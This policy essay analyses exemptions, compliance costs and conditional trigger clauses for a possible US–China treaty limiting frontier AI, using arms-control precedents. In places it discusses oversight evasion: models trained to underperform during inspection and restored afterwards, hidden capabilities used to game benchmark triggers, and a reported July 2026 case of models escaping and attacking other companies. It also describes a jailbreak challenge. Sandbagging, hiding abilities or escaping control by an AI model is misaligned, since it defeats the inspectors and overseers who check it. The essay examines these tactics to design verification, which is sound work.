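Suppose a carmaker trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on text and video, so that its cars can interpret unusual situations. It then uses another 10^22 FLOP to teach the model to drive. The first stage takes 3,000 times as much computation as the second, probably more than Kimi K3 used, and would produce a good starting point for a chatbot. An exemption for self-driving that covered both stages would therefore let the carmaker train a large general model. A drafter could instead exempt only the second stage and leave the first under the ordinary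 cap. The carmaker would then have to start from an existing general model, as many application developers already do.

Under a breadth rule, the company's lawyers would say that the same car's system only steers and brakes, and an inspector would reply that the model inside it can do much more.

The simplest way to abuse an exemption for applications is to label a general model "industrial." A developer trains a general model, adds a filter that refuses any question unrelated to machine tools, and sells it to factories, but keeps a copy without the filter. Under an activity rule the label makes no difference, because the rule restricts training a large new model and allows running an old one.

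A breadth rule could also deal with this model, but only if inspectors test it without the filter. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body require tests of models trained within the limits. A developer might still train the model to perform badly outside its intended use, then reverse that training after the inspectors leave. Negotiators would also have to define breadth themselves, because no existing treaty does. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the only binding international treaty on AI, a 2024 Council of Europe convention, covers AI systems in general and places no specific duties on general-purpose models.

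Defining the exemption by activity is therefore the best starting point, as long as the rule allows small changes. This approach fails outright only on the biology model, but it also depends on existing general models being safe to run, which is already doubtful where cyberattacks are concerned.

### What an outsider can see

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed an explanation for why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) but not others. They place each technology on two scales, which *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applied to general AI models.

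Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. When the two look alike, a state has to inspect more closely to catch cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When that use is widespread, an inspector checking one thing can learn about many others. Agreements are easiest when the military form looks different and the technology has few uses, and hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy.

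By the 1970s long-range missiles were relatively easy to limit because they had few uses and their silos looked nothing like civilian launch sites. Ships have many uses, but a battleship's guns and armour are hard to mistake, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could do without inspectors. A plant that makes reactor fuel can look just like one that makes bomb material, but such plants are few and isolated, so states have let inspectors in. Anti-satellite weapons were hard to limit by the late 1970s because they resembled ordinary spacecraft and inspections would have exposed much else in orbit. The superpowers tried several times to limit them and failed.

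Military and civilian uses of AI can be hard to separate, and the technology is both widespread and potentially destructive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes partnerships in which defence contractors build military applications on commercial companies' frontier models, so the same model may serve a bank and an army. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) contrasts AI with railways, which spread widely but had no destructive power of their own, and with nuclear technology, which is destructive but fairly well contained.

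China is also deliberately integrating AI into more of its economy. If it meets its target of 90% penetration for smart devices and agents by 2030, a foreign inspector in a Chinese data centre will be able to learn about far more of the economy than today. An application-focused state that may want a treaty one day therefore has a reason to settle the inspection rules before AI has spread that far.

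However, an exemption for applications only has to separate them from frontier development, which may be easier than separating military use from civilian use. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that limits on AI in general are unlikely to work but argues that superintelligence projects could do well on both scales. With present methods, they would need the very largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and no economy depends on superintelligence, since it doesn't exist yet. In a footnote, the paper concedes that the need for such large data centres could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far less computation.

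The visibility argument is better than the integration argument. No factory uses superintelligence, but many firms rent computing power from Alibaba, which also says it wants to build superintelligence. An inspector looking for a forbidden project there would walk past the servers those firms use. *The Manhattan Trap* recommends keeping superintelligence training clusters separate from the chips that run military AI, and the same separation would help protect commercial secrets.

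What an outsider can see also depends on the stage of development. *The GPT Dilemma* concludes that data, algorithms and computing power are all useful for almost any purpose, but that computing power offers the best chance of telling uses apart. Scher and colleagues describe one way to do this. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. Chips linked by slow cables can run a model for customers but are of little use for large training runs.

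An inspector could check those cables without reading any customer's data, which is a big advantage of defining the exemption by activity. To enforce a purpose rule, the inspector would have to find out whether the customer was a hospital or an army, and a method rule would require reading the training code, which is often the developer's most valuable secret.

### The right to peaceful nuclear energy

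The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to ban a weapon while protecting the related civilian industry. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that these countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on this treaty's, including its promise to share the benefits.

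The most useful physical boundary is enrichment, the percentage of uranium that is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7% this isotope, most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons usually use about 90%. The treaty sets no maximum, but specialists treat 20% as the line between low and high enrichment.

The line is less sharp than these percentages make it look, because most of the work comes at the beginning. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, a country that has enriched uranium to 4% has done about two-thirds of the work of making it weapons-grade. At 20% it has done about nine-tenths, and at 60% nearly all of it.

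Iran exploited this by always calling its programme peaceful while expanding what it did under that label. In 2015 it accepted a 3.67% ceiling on uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%, far beyond what any power station needs. Other governments could at least point to a number that Iran had exceeded, which was much easier than proving what it intended.

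North Korea abused the exemption differently. It joined the treaty, built up nuclear facilities and expertise, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A state can do permitted work until it is close to the forbidden result and then withdraw from the treaty.

Pre-training a general AI model resembles the early stages of uranium enrichment. If a bank fine-tunes DeepSeek's V4-Pro on 100 million tokens of its own records, it adds about three millionths to the computation used to train the model. The model gained almost all of its capability before anyone decided what it was for. If an exemption based on purpose also covers pre-training, a state could accumulate large general models under it, as Iran accumulated uranium. The comparison is imperfect because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, whereas physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs.

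Peaceful nuclear plants are exempt from the ban on nuclear weapons, but they have never been exempt from inspection. States have tolerated this partly because the plants are few and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the economy, whereas inspecting AI data centres would reveal much more.

### Chemical weapons and the uses of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine how closely inspectors monitor the chemicals on them.

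The strictest schedule includes a nitrogen mustard that doctors have used as a cancer drug. A country may make and keep a total of up to one tonne of the chemicals on this schedule for medicine, research and protection. Chlorine is not on any schedule, because the world needs huge quantities of it to treat water and make plastics.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban by purpose covers chemicals that are not on its lists. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018, which was a violation even though chlorine is on none of the lists. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. The convention's members added them to the strictest list only in 2019, after a poisoning in England the year before, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

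An exemption defined by purpose can be read broadly, however. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, mainly so that police can use tear gas. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic related to fentanyl into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement. The convention's members didn't decide until 2021 that the permission excluded aerosols of this kind.

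An AI treaty could borrow the test of type and quantity. An inspector who doubted a carmaker's exemption would ask whether the type of training data and the amount of FLOP were appropriate for a driving system. The carmaker's first training stage would fail this test because it used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a library of novels and legal documents. Scher and colleagues go further by removing the need to establish a developer's motives. Under their proposal, unauthorised development that breaks their limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

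An AI agreement could also borrow the idea of schedules from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would cover the biology model. Medicine would stay exempt, but a short list would name abilities that need extra safeguards whatever the purpose, such as designing nerve agents or making a virus spread more easily. The developer might have to screen users and keep records of their requests. This would have little effect on most drug companies, since few of them want to make molecules more toxic. The list would need revision far more often than the chemical schedules, because a new model can have an ability that nobody thought to list.

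Companies will try to widen any exemption that is worth money. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers with an economic stake would work hard to satisfy a condition for relaxing a treaty, whatever the condition was intended to mean. They would presumably work just as hard to have their systems classed as "industrial", whatever that word was intended to cover.

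A drafter could limit the damage by basing the basic exemption on the type of activity. Running existing models would be exempt, and so would training and fine-tuning below a set number of FLOP. A developer in a named field such as medicine could apply for a higher limit if its data and scale fitted the purpose, but general pre-training would never qualify. The list of dangerous abilities would override all of these permissions.

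The larger allowances could also expire after two years unless both governments renewed them, so that old allowances couldn't grow unnoticed. But China would then need American consent for each renewal, and a carmaker in Shenzhen could lose its allowance over a tariff dispute. If allowances renewed automatically unless the technical body found abuse, the carmaker could plan further ahead, but stopping abuse would depend on inspectors detecting it.

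## Costs that reach applications despite an exemption

An exemption for applications protects what a company does with AI, but it doesn't protect everything the company depends on. A carmaker in Shenzhen that was allowed to run and fine-tune every model it uses could still be worse off if the general models it starts from stopped improving, if its computers had to move to a monitored site, or if Chinese engineers could no longer design better chips for its cars.

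### Whether adoption needs better models

How much a halt in frontier models would hurt depends on what is holding adoption back. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* summarises his theory that being the first country to develop such a technology matters less than people tend to think, and spreading it widely matters more. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that China is weak at spreading technology, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills. If he is right, a factory in Chongqing needs people who can install and use a model more than it needs a better model.

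Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reached a similar view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and adoption, which is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and their work.

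Many industrial uses seem to need little from frontier models. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a Guangdong factory where AI inspects products using data from connected cameras. Repair rates fell by 20%, saving more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. Such a system needs a small vision model trained on production-line images and modest hardware on site. Luong also cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can do most of the routine steps in an agent's work at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models.

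In medicine the scarce input is often patient records. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts from an AI conference in Shanghai, describes a heart-disease model that came out of a 15-year study of 150,000 people. The model would give a person who later had a serious cardiac event a higher risk than a person who didn't about 78% of the time. A larger language model would not have shortened the study.

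Other products weren't practical until models improved. In early 2025, the best models could manage hour-long tasks, which was not much use to a company that wants work done overnight. Robots still need better models. Graylin and colleagues report that Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, made only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025, and that the real constraint on Chinese robots is software, especially for handling objects. A government that has made robots a target industry can't assume that today's models are good enough.

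The best recent evidence on output partly supports both sides. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three saved 180% more changes to their code, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores gained many new apps, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

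Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace that work, and the answer is not very easily (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). A simplified version of their model with equal weights, which are invented, shows what this implies:

Output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

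Code, review and output all start at 1. If AI doubles the code and people review no more than before, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and code beyond that adds almost nothing. A better code-writing model is therefore worth little to a company until it also takes over some of the reviewing.

However, a freeze in 2022, when only autocomplete was widely available, would have prevented about two-thirds of the eventual gain. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and the agents that work alongside developers raised them by about another 20%. The newest, most autonomous agents seem to have added almost nothing, though developers had not had them for long. The study also leaves out most of the software that banks and factories write for themselves.

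On this evidence, an application-focused state could spend several years putting the models it already has to use, so a freeze would do little harm to its applications at first. The loss would grow later, mostly in agents and robots. That is a problem for China, which has set targets for both.

### Building on other people's models

Few companies that use AI train a general model. By the end of 2025, according to Luong, developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. ByteDance adapted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to caption videos, and the result became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. A Shanghai laboratory turned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model into a robot controller. Companies can adapt a model like this in days if someone else has already trained the base model.

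A robot maker may therefore depend on Alibaba for its next base model, and Chinese developers in turn learn partly from American models. If only the American companies stopped, Chinese developers would soon have less to learn from them but could still make some progress on their own. Luong credits them with important advances in efficient model design.

How much a training cap affects exempt applications depends on its level. Luong reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the strictest proposed cap of 10^24. A cap of 4 × 10^25, near the largest Chinese run, would allow a model 26 times as large to be trained on that text. Most of the base models that factories and robot makers adapt would fit under the higher cap, but the lower one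 would rule out many new ones.

### Limits on publishing weights

A treaty might forbid developers to publish the weights (parameters) of powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Such a rule would hurt China's export strategy. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers pay little for AI services other than video generation, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts downloads of Qwen models at nearly one billion and argues that cheap, open models underpin China's diplomacy in the developing world.

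American customers would lose too. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter's customers shop around more than most, so the share across all American companies is probably lower.

A ban on publishing weights would not end these exports, because foreigners could still pay to use models on Chinese servers. But many foreign users choose open models so that they can run them on their own machines, adapt them freely and keep their data at home. A ministry in Jakarta might accept a Chinese model that runs on its own machines but refuse to send its files to Hangzhou.

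Beijing has considered restricting access to model weights for its own reasons. According to Chatham House, Chinese agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in 2026 whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models, so the idea may have been narrow or contested. If China does keep the weights of its most capable models at home, a treaty requiring the same would add very little to its burden.

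A drafter could reduce the burden by forbidding publication only when a model fails a test for a specific danger, such as helping with biological weapons. The small models behind most of the Qwen adaptations would probably pass. A ban on publishing any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP would be simpler to enforce but would also stop the release of harmless models.

### Registering chips and admitting inspectors

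Compliance might take a lot of work. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it to a declared site and register it. The country would have to record each cluster's location, chips, serial numbers and connections, and update the register every 90 days. Anyone planning to move AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

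Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because companies already rent computing power this way. They are right about an AI office assistant, but the change would be harder for a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines or a factory whose equipment has to react within milliseconds.

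The draft's definition could also accidentally cover ordinary factories, because it adds together AI chips in the same place. Suppose a car plant has 400 inspection cameras, each with a small computer a twentieth as fast as an H100. Together they equal 20 H100s. Read literally, the draft would require the plant to become a declared site with foreign inspectors, although nobody could train a large model on its cameras. Counting only chips with fast connections between them would solve this.

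Inspections would burden a large cloud company more than paperwork would, because inspectors might see more than they came to check. The draft allows more automatic checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, but it would also allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country. China and the United States would both have to approve each inspection, so China could refuse one, but refusing would make it look guilty.

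Interviews with researchers would affect fewer people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and most factories and hospitals employ no such staff. Officials from the researcher's own government could sit in on the interview. Chinese security officials might object more to a clause under which each country would offer asylum to people who report the other's violations.

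Such objections also arise outside China. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that Soviet leaders resisted inspections for much of the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield advises inspecting only the largest clusters.

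Better hardware could eventually replace some of the inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and rates how ready each one is. The first two columns of the table give some of these ratings, and the third is a judgement about what each check would expose.

| Check | Readiness in April 2026 | What the other side learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
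| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | Potentially a lot about the site and its customers |
| Measuring a site's electricity use | Usable now for rough estimates | Roughly how busy the site is |
| Register of chips | Needs engineering but no new research | How many chips there are, and where |
| Software that confirms a chip's location | Needs engineering but no new research | Where the chip is |
| Meter on the chip that counts FLOP | Needs research | Little beyond the amount of computation |

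*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly rates counting the chips in a data centre as highly feasible within a year. The on-chip meter would expose the least about a company's applications, but Ansari cites an estimate that such devices would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to come into use. A state that signs a treaty in 2027 would therefore have to accept the more intrusive checks until between 2032 and 2035.

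A drafter can do more by changing which clusters inspectors visit. The 16-chip limit suits a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, and a higher cap allows a higher limit. In nine months, about the longest a training run makes sense, 1,000 H100s can do roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the cap were 4 × 10^25 FLOP, inspectors could ignore any cluster of up to 1,000 H100s, which would exempt nearly every hospital and factory from inspection. The limit would start at about sixty times the current 16 chips, though it would have to come down as training methods improved.

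### Chipmakers and data centres

A cap on training would probably do Chinese chipmakers little harm by itself. Chinese laboratories rarely train their largest models on domestic chips, so fewer giant training runs would mostly reduce orders for Nvidia. Huawei would still lose some business. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Graylin and colleagues saw at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, links up to 8,192 Huawei chips and is suited to large training runs as well as to serving many customers at once.

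The draft treaty goes much further than a training cap. It restricts research into better AI chips and how to make them, lets the United States and China jointly limit annual production, and gives each a veto over transfers of chipmaking equipment. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and a research ban could hold them there. This would make every use of AI in China more expensive, including uses the treaty is supposed to leave alone, because better chips do the same work with less electricity. Graylin also cites US Congress projections that Chinese companies will match Nvidia's H200 in 2028, so a ban that began in 2027 would come at a particularly bad time for them.

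Scher and colleagues want these restrictions because more efficient chips would make it easier to hide a data centre. Preventing that is a real benefit, but negotiators could leave the restrictions out without loosening the limit on unmonitored clusters. The draft measures clusters by computing power rather than number of chips, so a company with better chips could own fewer of them before it had to register.

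Another clause would let inspectors slow the connections between chips to prevent large training runs. This would affect Huawei more than Nvidia, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking many of them closely. Exempting each Huawei SuperPoD would not work well, because a full one could reach a cap of 4 × 10^25 FLOP in less than four months if each of its chips did half the work of an H100. Inspectors could monitor these machines instead of slowing their connections, which would spare industry but sacrifice some secrecy.

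The money China has already spent on data centres is a smaller concern. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes a national programme of eight computing hubs, a state AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and city vouchers that cover part of a company's computing bill. Shanghai pays up to 80% of some training fees. A cap would leave part of this support without a purpose, and local officials would complain because their careers depend on visible results.

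But most of the chips could run models for customers instead. Luong notes that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where electricity is heavily subsidised, were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity in 2025. Those centres were short of customers before anyone proposed a treaty to Beijing. The national hubs might even make registration easier, since the government is already concentrating computing power in a few places.

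### The complaint that a freeze fixes the ranking

Chinese officials could object that a freeze would leave the United States permanently ahead just as China is quickly catching up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened chip controls. Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* reports a similar estimate of "100 days".

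A cap on the United States, as the leader, also stops its lead over China from growing. Luong cites a forecast that the main Chinese cloud companies will spend less than $40 billion in 2026. The four largest American ones have announced $650 billion. Another estimate put Chinese spending at up to $98 billion in 2025, which is still far behind. If computing power matters more in the next few years than it did in the last few, China's progress could reverse.

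A Chinese official might think that without a freeze, the gap will either close completely or grow to twelve months. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected gap is six months, twice today's gap of about three, so the official should prefer the freeze. If the official is 80% sure of catching up, the expected gap is 2.4 months, and the race looks slightly better. The break-even point is a 75% chance of catching up. A real official would also care about the risks of the race itself and might not count every month of the gap equally.

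The complaint is strongest against a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which would hold new Chinese models well below the American models already in use. It is much weaker if the cap is near the largest Chinese training run, because Chinese developers could then close most of the gap while American developers did not advance.

An application-focused state should in any case care more about who makes the best use of AI. The executives and investors in Shen's article think China is ahead in getting AI applications to ordinary users. A freeze at the frontier would make that competition more important, which should suit China. Ding would be less sure, because his book, as described in an interview in The Wire China, argues that the United States is better than China at spreading new technologies.

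### Which costs are largest

Ansari's survey leaves out economic costs, and nobody seems to have estimated the other costs together, so the order in this table is a matter of judgement. The order assumes a treaty with all the clauses discussed above.

| Cost to an application-focused state | Size | What drafting can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on chip research and production | Very large, because they make all AI use more expensive | Remove nearly all of it by omitting the clauses |
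| Inspection and registration | Large, mainly because of exposed secrets | Spare most application companies by raising the size limit |
| Ban on publishing weights | Large for AI developers, moderate for others | Remove most of it by covering only models with dangerous abilities |
| Slower improvement of base models | Small at first, then growing | Reduce it with a higher cap |
| Frozen ranking | Moderate, and possibly a gain | Reduce it with a cap near the largest Chinese run |
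| Idle data centres | Small | Little, and little is needed |

If negotiators leave out the limits on chip research and production, inspection becomes the largest burden. That burden can't shrink much while the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, because a cap that low requires inspectors to track clusters of a few dozen chips. In the first few years, inspection could easily burden Chinese hospitals and factories more than the loss of new models would.

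## Terms that take effect only when a trigger is met

A conditional term is a limit that states agree to now but that takes effect only if a specified event occurs or an AI system reaches a specified capability. Nobody has to stop any activity when states sign, and foreign inspectors may never arrive.

The idea came from AI scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who in 2024 proposed "if-then commitments" that would take effect if anyone found certain dangerous abilities in a frontier model. The non-profit Existential Risk Observatory then applied the idea to a treaty in an article for TIME. Under the treaty, the United States, China and other members would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control.

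### The same clause at 5% and at 60%

Two imaginary states are considering a clause that would cap training once AI systems could do most AI research without people. One state gives this a 5% chance of ever happening, and the other gives it 60%. They agree that the cap, if it took effect, would cost each of them $100 billion in frontier progress, which they would value only if AI became that powerful, and $20 billion in inspections and lost applications. Each would also spend $2 billion on preparation, such as a register of chips, whether or not the cap took effect. The table is in billions of dollars.

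| Part of the cost | State that expects 5% | State that expects 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost frontier progress (100 if the trigger fires) | 5 | 60 |
| Inspections and lost applications (20 if it fires) | 1 | 12 |
| Preparation | 2 | 2 |
| Total for the conditional cap | 8 | 74 |
| Total for a cap that starts at once | 25 | 80 |

The believing state loses nine times as much from the same clause as the doubting one. Making the cap conditional reduces the doubting state's loss by 17 and the believing state's by only 6, and the entire reduction comes from inspections and applications. For each state, the loss from forgone frontier progress is the same under either cap, because a state that doubts powerful AI already discounts that progress. Conditions are therefore most useful for intrusive limits and add little to a limit that only forbids something the state doesn't expect to want.

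The doubting state doesn't expect to gain much either. Suppose each state would value the other's restraint at 150 if the trigger fired. The expected value of that restraint is 7.5 to the doubting state, for a net loss of 0.5, and 90 to the believing state, for a net gain of 16. The believing state could pay for the other's preparation and both would gain. IFP similarly argues that people who disagree about how far AI research can speed up might still agree on a concrete threshold.

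This bargain is fragile because it depends on a disagreement that meeting the trigger would settle. When the trigger is met, the doubting state's expected cost of 8 becomes an actual cost of more than 120, just as the state learns that frontier AI is far more valuable than it had thought. It would still have a reason to comply if it could see the other state complying, but its willingness to sign years earlier would be poor evidence that it would comply.

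How little China gives up also depends on how the trigger is worded. A Chinese official who sees a 5% chance of AGI might see a 90% chance that some model will reach a particular test score. If the clause used that score as its trigger, China would give up nearly as much as it would under an immediate limit.

### What the proposals ask for today

Under IFP's plan, chips and staff would shift away from automated AI research only after a company crossed a set threshold. For now, IFP only wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, to write guidelines on the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research needs, and ways to move resources without ruining the companies. Foreign developers could comment on the guidelines.

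IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines. It thinks their main value is that officials and companies would have planned for a sudden jump in capability. The joint guidelines it wants from the US–China dialogue would require little from China beyond its diplomats' time, but they may not restrain anyone later if nobody has committed to following them.

Scher and colleagues offer a six-stage route to their treaty as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both governments would start tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres, and warn each other before very large training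 runs.

The incident channel and the promise about military AI that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 would fit easily into the first two stages. Negotiators would work out limits and test ways to check them in the third stage, and the full agreement would begin in the fourth. The last two stages are for learning how to build superintelligence safely and then doing so.

Under a staged approach, no event obliges the parties to move from one stage to the next, so a state with doubts can stop whenever the next step looks too burdensome. Starting therefore commits it to little. But a dangerous model could appear while the two governments are still exchanging lists of data centres.

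The AI Futures Project suggests that it may be better to start with American regulation and expand it into international coordination later. This would require nothing of China at first.

Barnett wants governments to keep the option of restraint open without deciding whether to use it. They would locate AI chips and require the next generation of chips to prove their location to work. They would keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and fund tools that can tell training from inference. AI companies would have to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware. The two governments would share some of this information with each other.

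Barnett thinks these measures would impose "relatively small costs today". That seems right for reporting and for research into monitoring tools. Chip tracking could burden some hospitals and factories, though much less than inspections would. But Barnett would also keep the supply chain concentrated, using export controls to deny chipmaking equipment to countries unlikely to accept later verification. If China were one of them, it would immediately lose some of its ability to make good chips, even if no trigger was ever met. A drafter who wanted China's signature would have to leave this measure out.

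Governments could do much of the remaining preparation without a treaty. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that binding agreements with real force are probably not possible now. He proposes that each country improve its own safety work for its own reasons, while the two exchange methods of testing for dangerous abilities. He opposes trading US chips for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks half-hearted safety work would fail. Exchanging test methods could make a later trigger easier to agree on, since two governments that have never compared tests would struggle to agree on which results count as dangerous. It would not prove that either side was doing what it said.

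### Choosing the trigger

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests defining measurable levels of capability, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help, and attaching a required response to each. A treaty's terms could also take effect when machines do a set share of AI research, when a serious incident occurs, or when a panel judges that they should.

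| Trigger | How early it fires | How hard it is to game | Whether a doubting state would accept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | Early, if the threshold is low | Not very hard: a developer can hide a model's ability | Yes, if it doubts that any model will reach the score |
| Share of research done by AI | Early for runaway research, but misses other dangers | Easy: companies supply the figures | Perhaps, but it would resist the access needed to check |
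| Serious incident | Late | Hard to fake on a large scale, easier to hide | Most likely |
| Panel's judgement | Potentially earliest | Hard to train a model for, but open to political pressure | Probably only with a veto |

A score may be too imprecise to serve as a trigger, even though it looks objective. Suppose a treaty set the trigger at a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of skilled work. METR estimates that the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours. If that doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach the trigger in about nine and a half months. But their current horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, so they could reach it in as few as five months or as many as fourteen.

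Test scores are also hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that small changes to a test's wording can change the result a lot. It cites the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about viruses is different from helping a novice make one. Righetti suggests a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help. A sceptical government would find a positive result much harder to dismiss than a test score, but the trial would take longer.

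The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to the danger many of these clauses address. Outsiders could roughly estimate a company's research computing by subtracting what it uses to serve customers from the total it owns. But felipecalerof points out in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a company could evade this check by recording research as customer service. Other measures of automation also rely mostly on information that only the company has.

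An incident is the easiest trigger to explain to the public, and Scholefield and colleagues worry that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. But somebody has to decide which incidents are serious enough to count. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A treaty would also need a duty to report incidents. IFP says that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had escaped and attacked other companies in July 2026. Somebody who wanted the limit to take effect might also cause an incident on purpose.

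A panel can weigh all of this evidence together. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which any model above a training compute threshold would undergo audits. If a network of national AI safety institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to pause its development. Scholefield and colleagues name five Chinese organisations that do similar work to these institutes, so China would have candidates for the network.

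Who bears the burden of proof would matter more than who sits on the panel. A doubting state might agree to a limit that applied only if the panel showed a model was dangerous, because it would expect the panel never to succeed. If developers instead had to show that a model was safe, the limit might apply to almost every new model, because even the British institute says its tests can't certify safety. A doubting state would also want a veto, but that would let it block the limit just when the evidence supported imposing it.

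Panels are also slow. To avoid delay, felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit-breakers, which would slow AI development as soon as a measurement crossed a threshold. A treaty could combine the two by halting the largest training runs for thirty days when a test score crossed a threshold, while the panel decided whether to extend the halt. Each state would then lose a month of frontier training to a false alarm, which a skeptical state should find easier to accept than an open-ended cap.

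### When the limits should loosen

By contrast, Finke asks what should allow states to raise or end a cap. Past treaties offer little guidance. The survey covers agreements on nuclear missiles, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and finds none that states the conditions under which its work would be complete. They mostly say how long they last and how a member may leave. The START treaty on nuclear weapons was to run for 15 years and could be extended by five. The Paris climate agreement has no end date, but a member could leave after three years with a year's notice, and the United States has left twice this way.

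A good condition for loosening a cap would accurately indicate that the danger had fallen, and every party could tell when it had been met. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure safety, and companies can spend the year before it preparing to race. A condition based on safety research is more relevant but can seem to be met too soon. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

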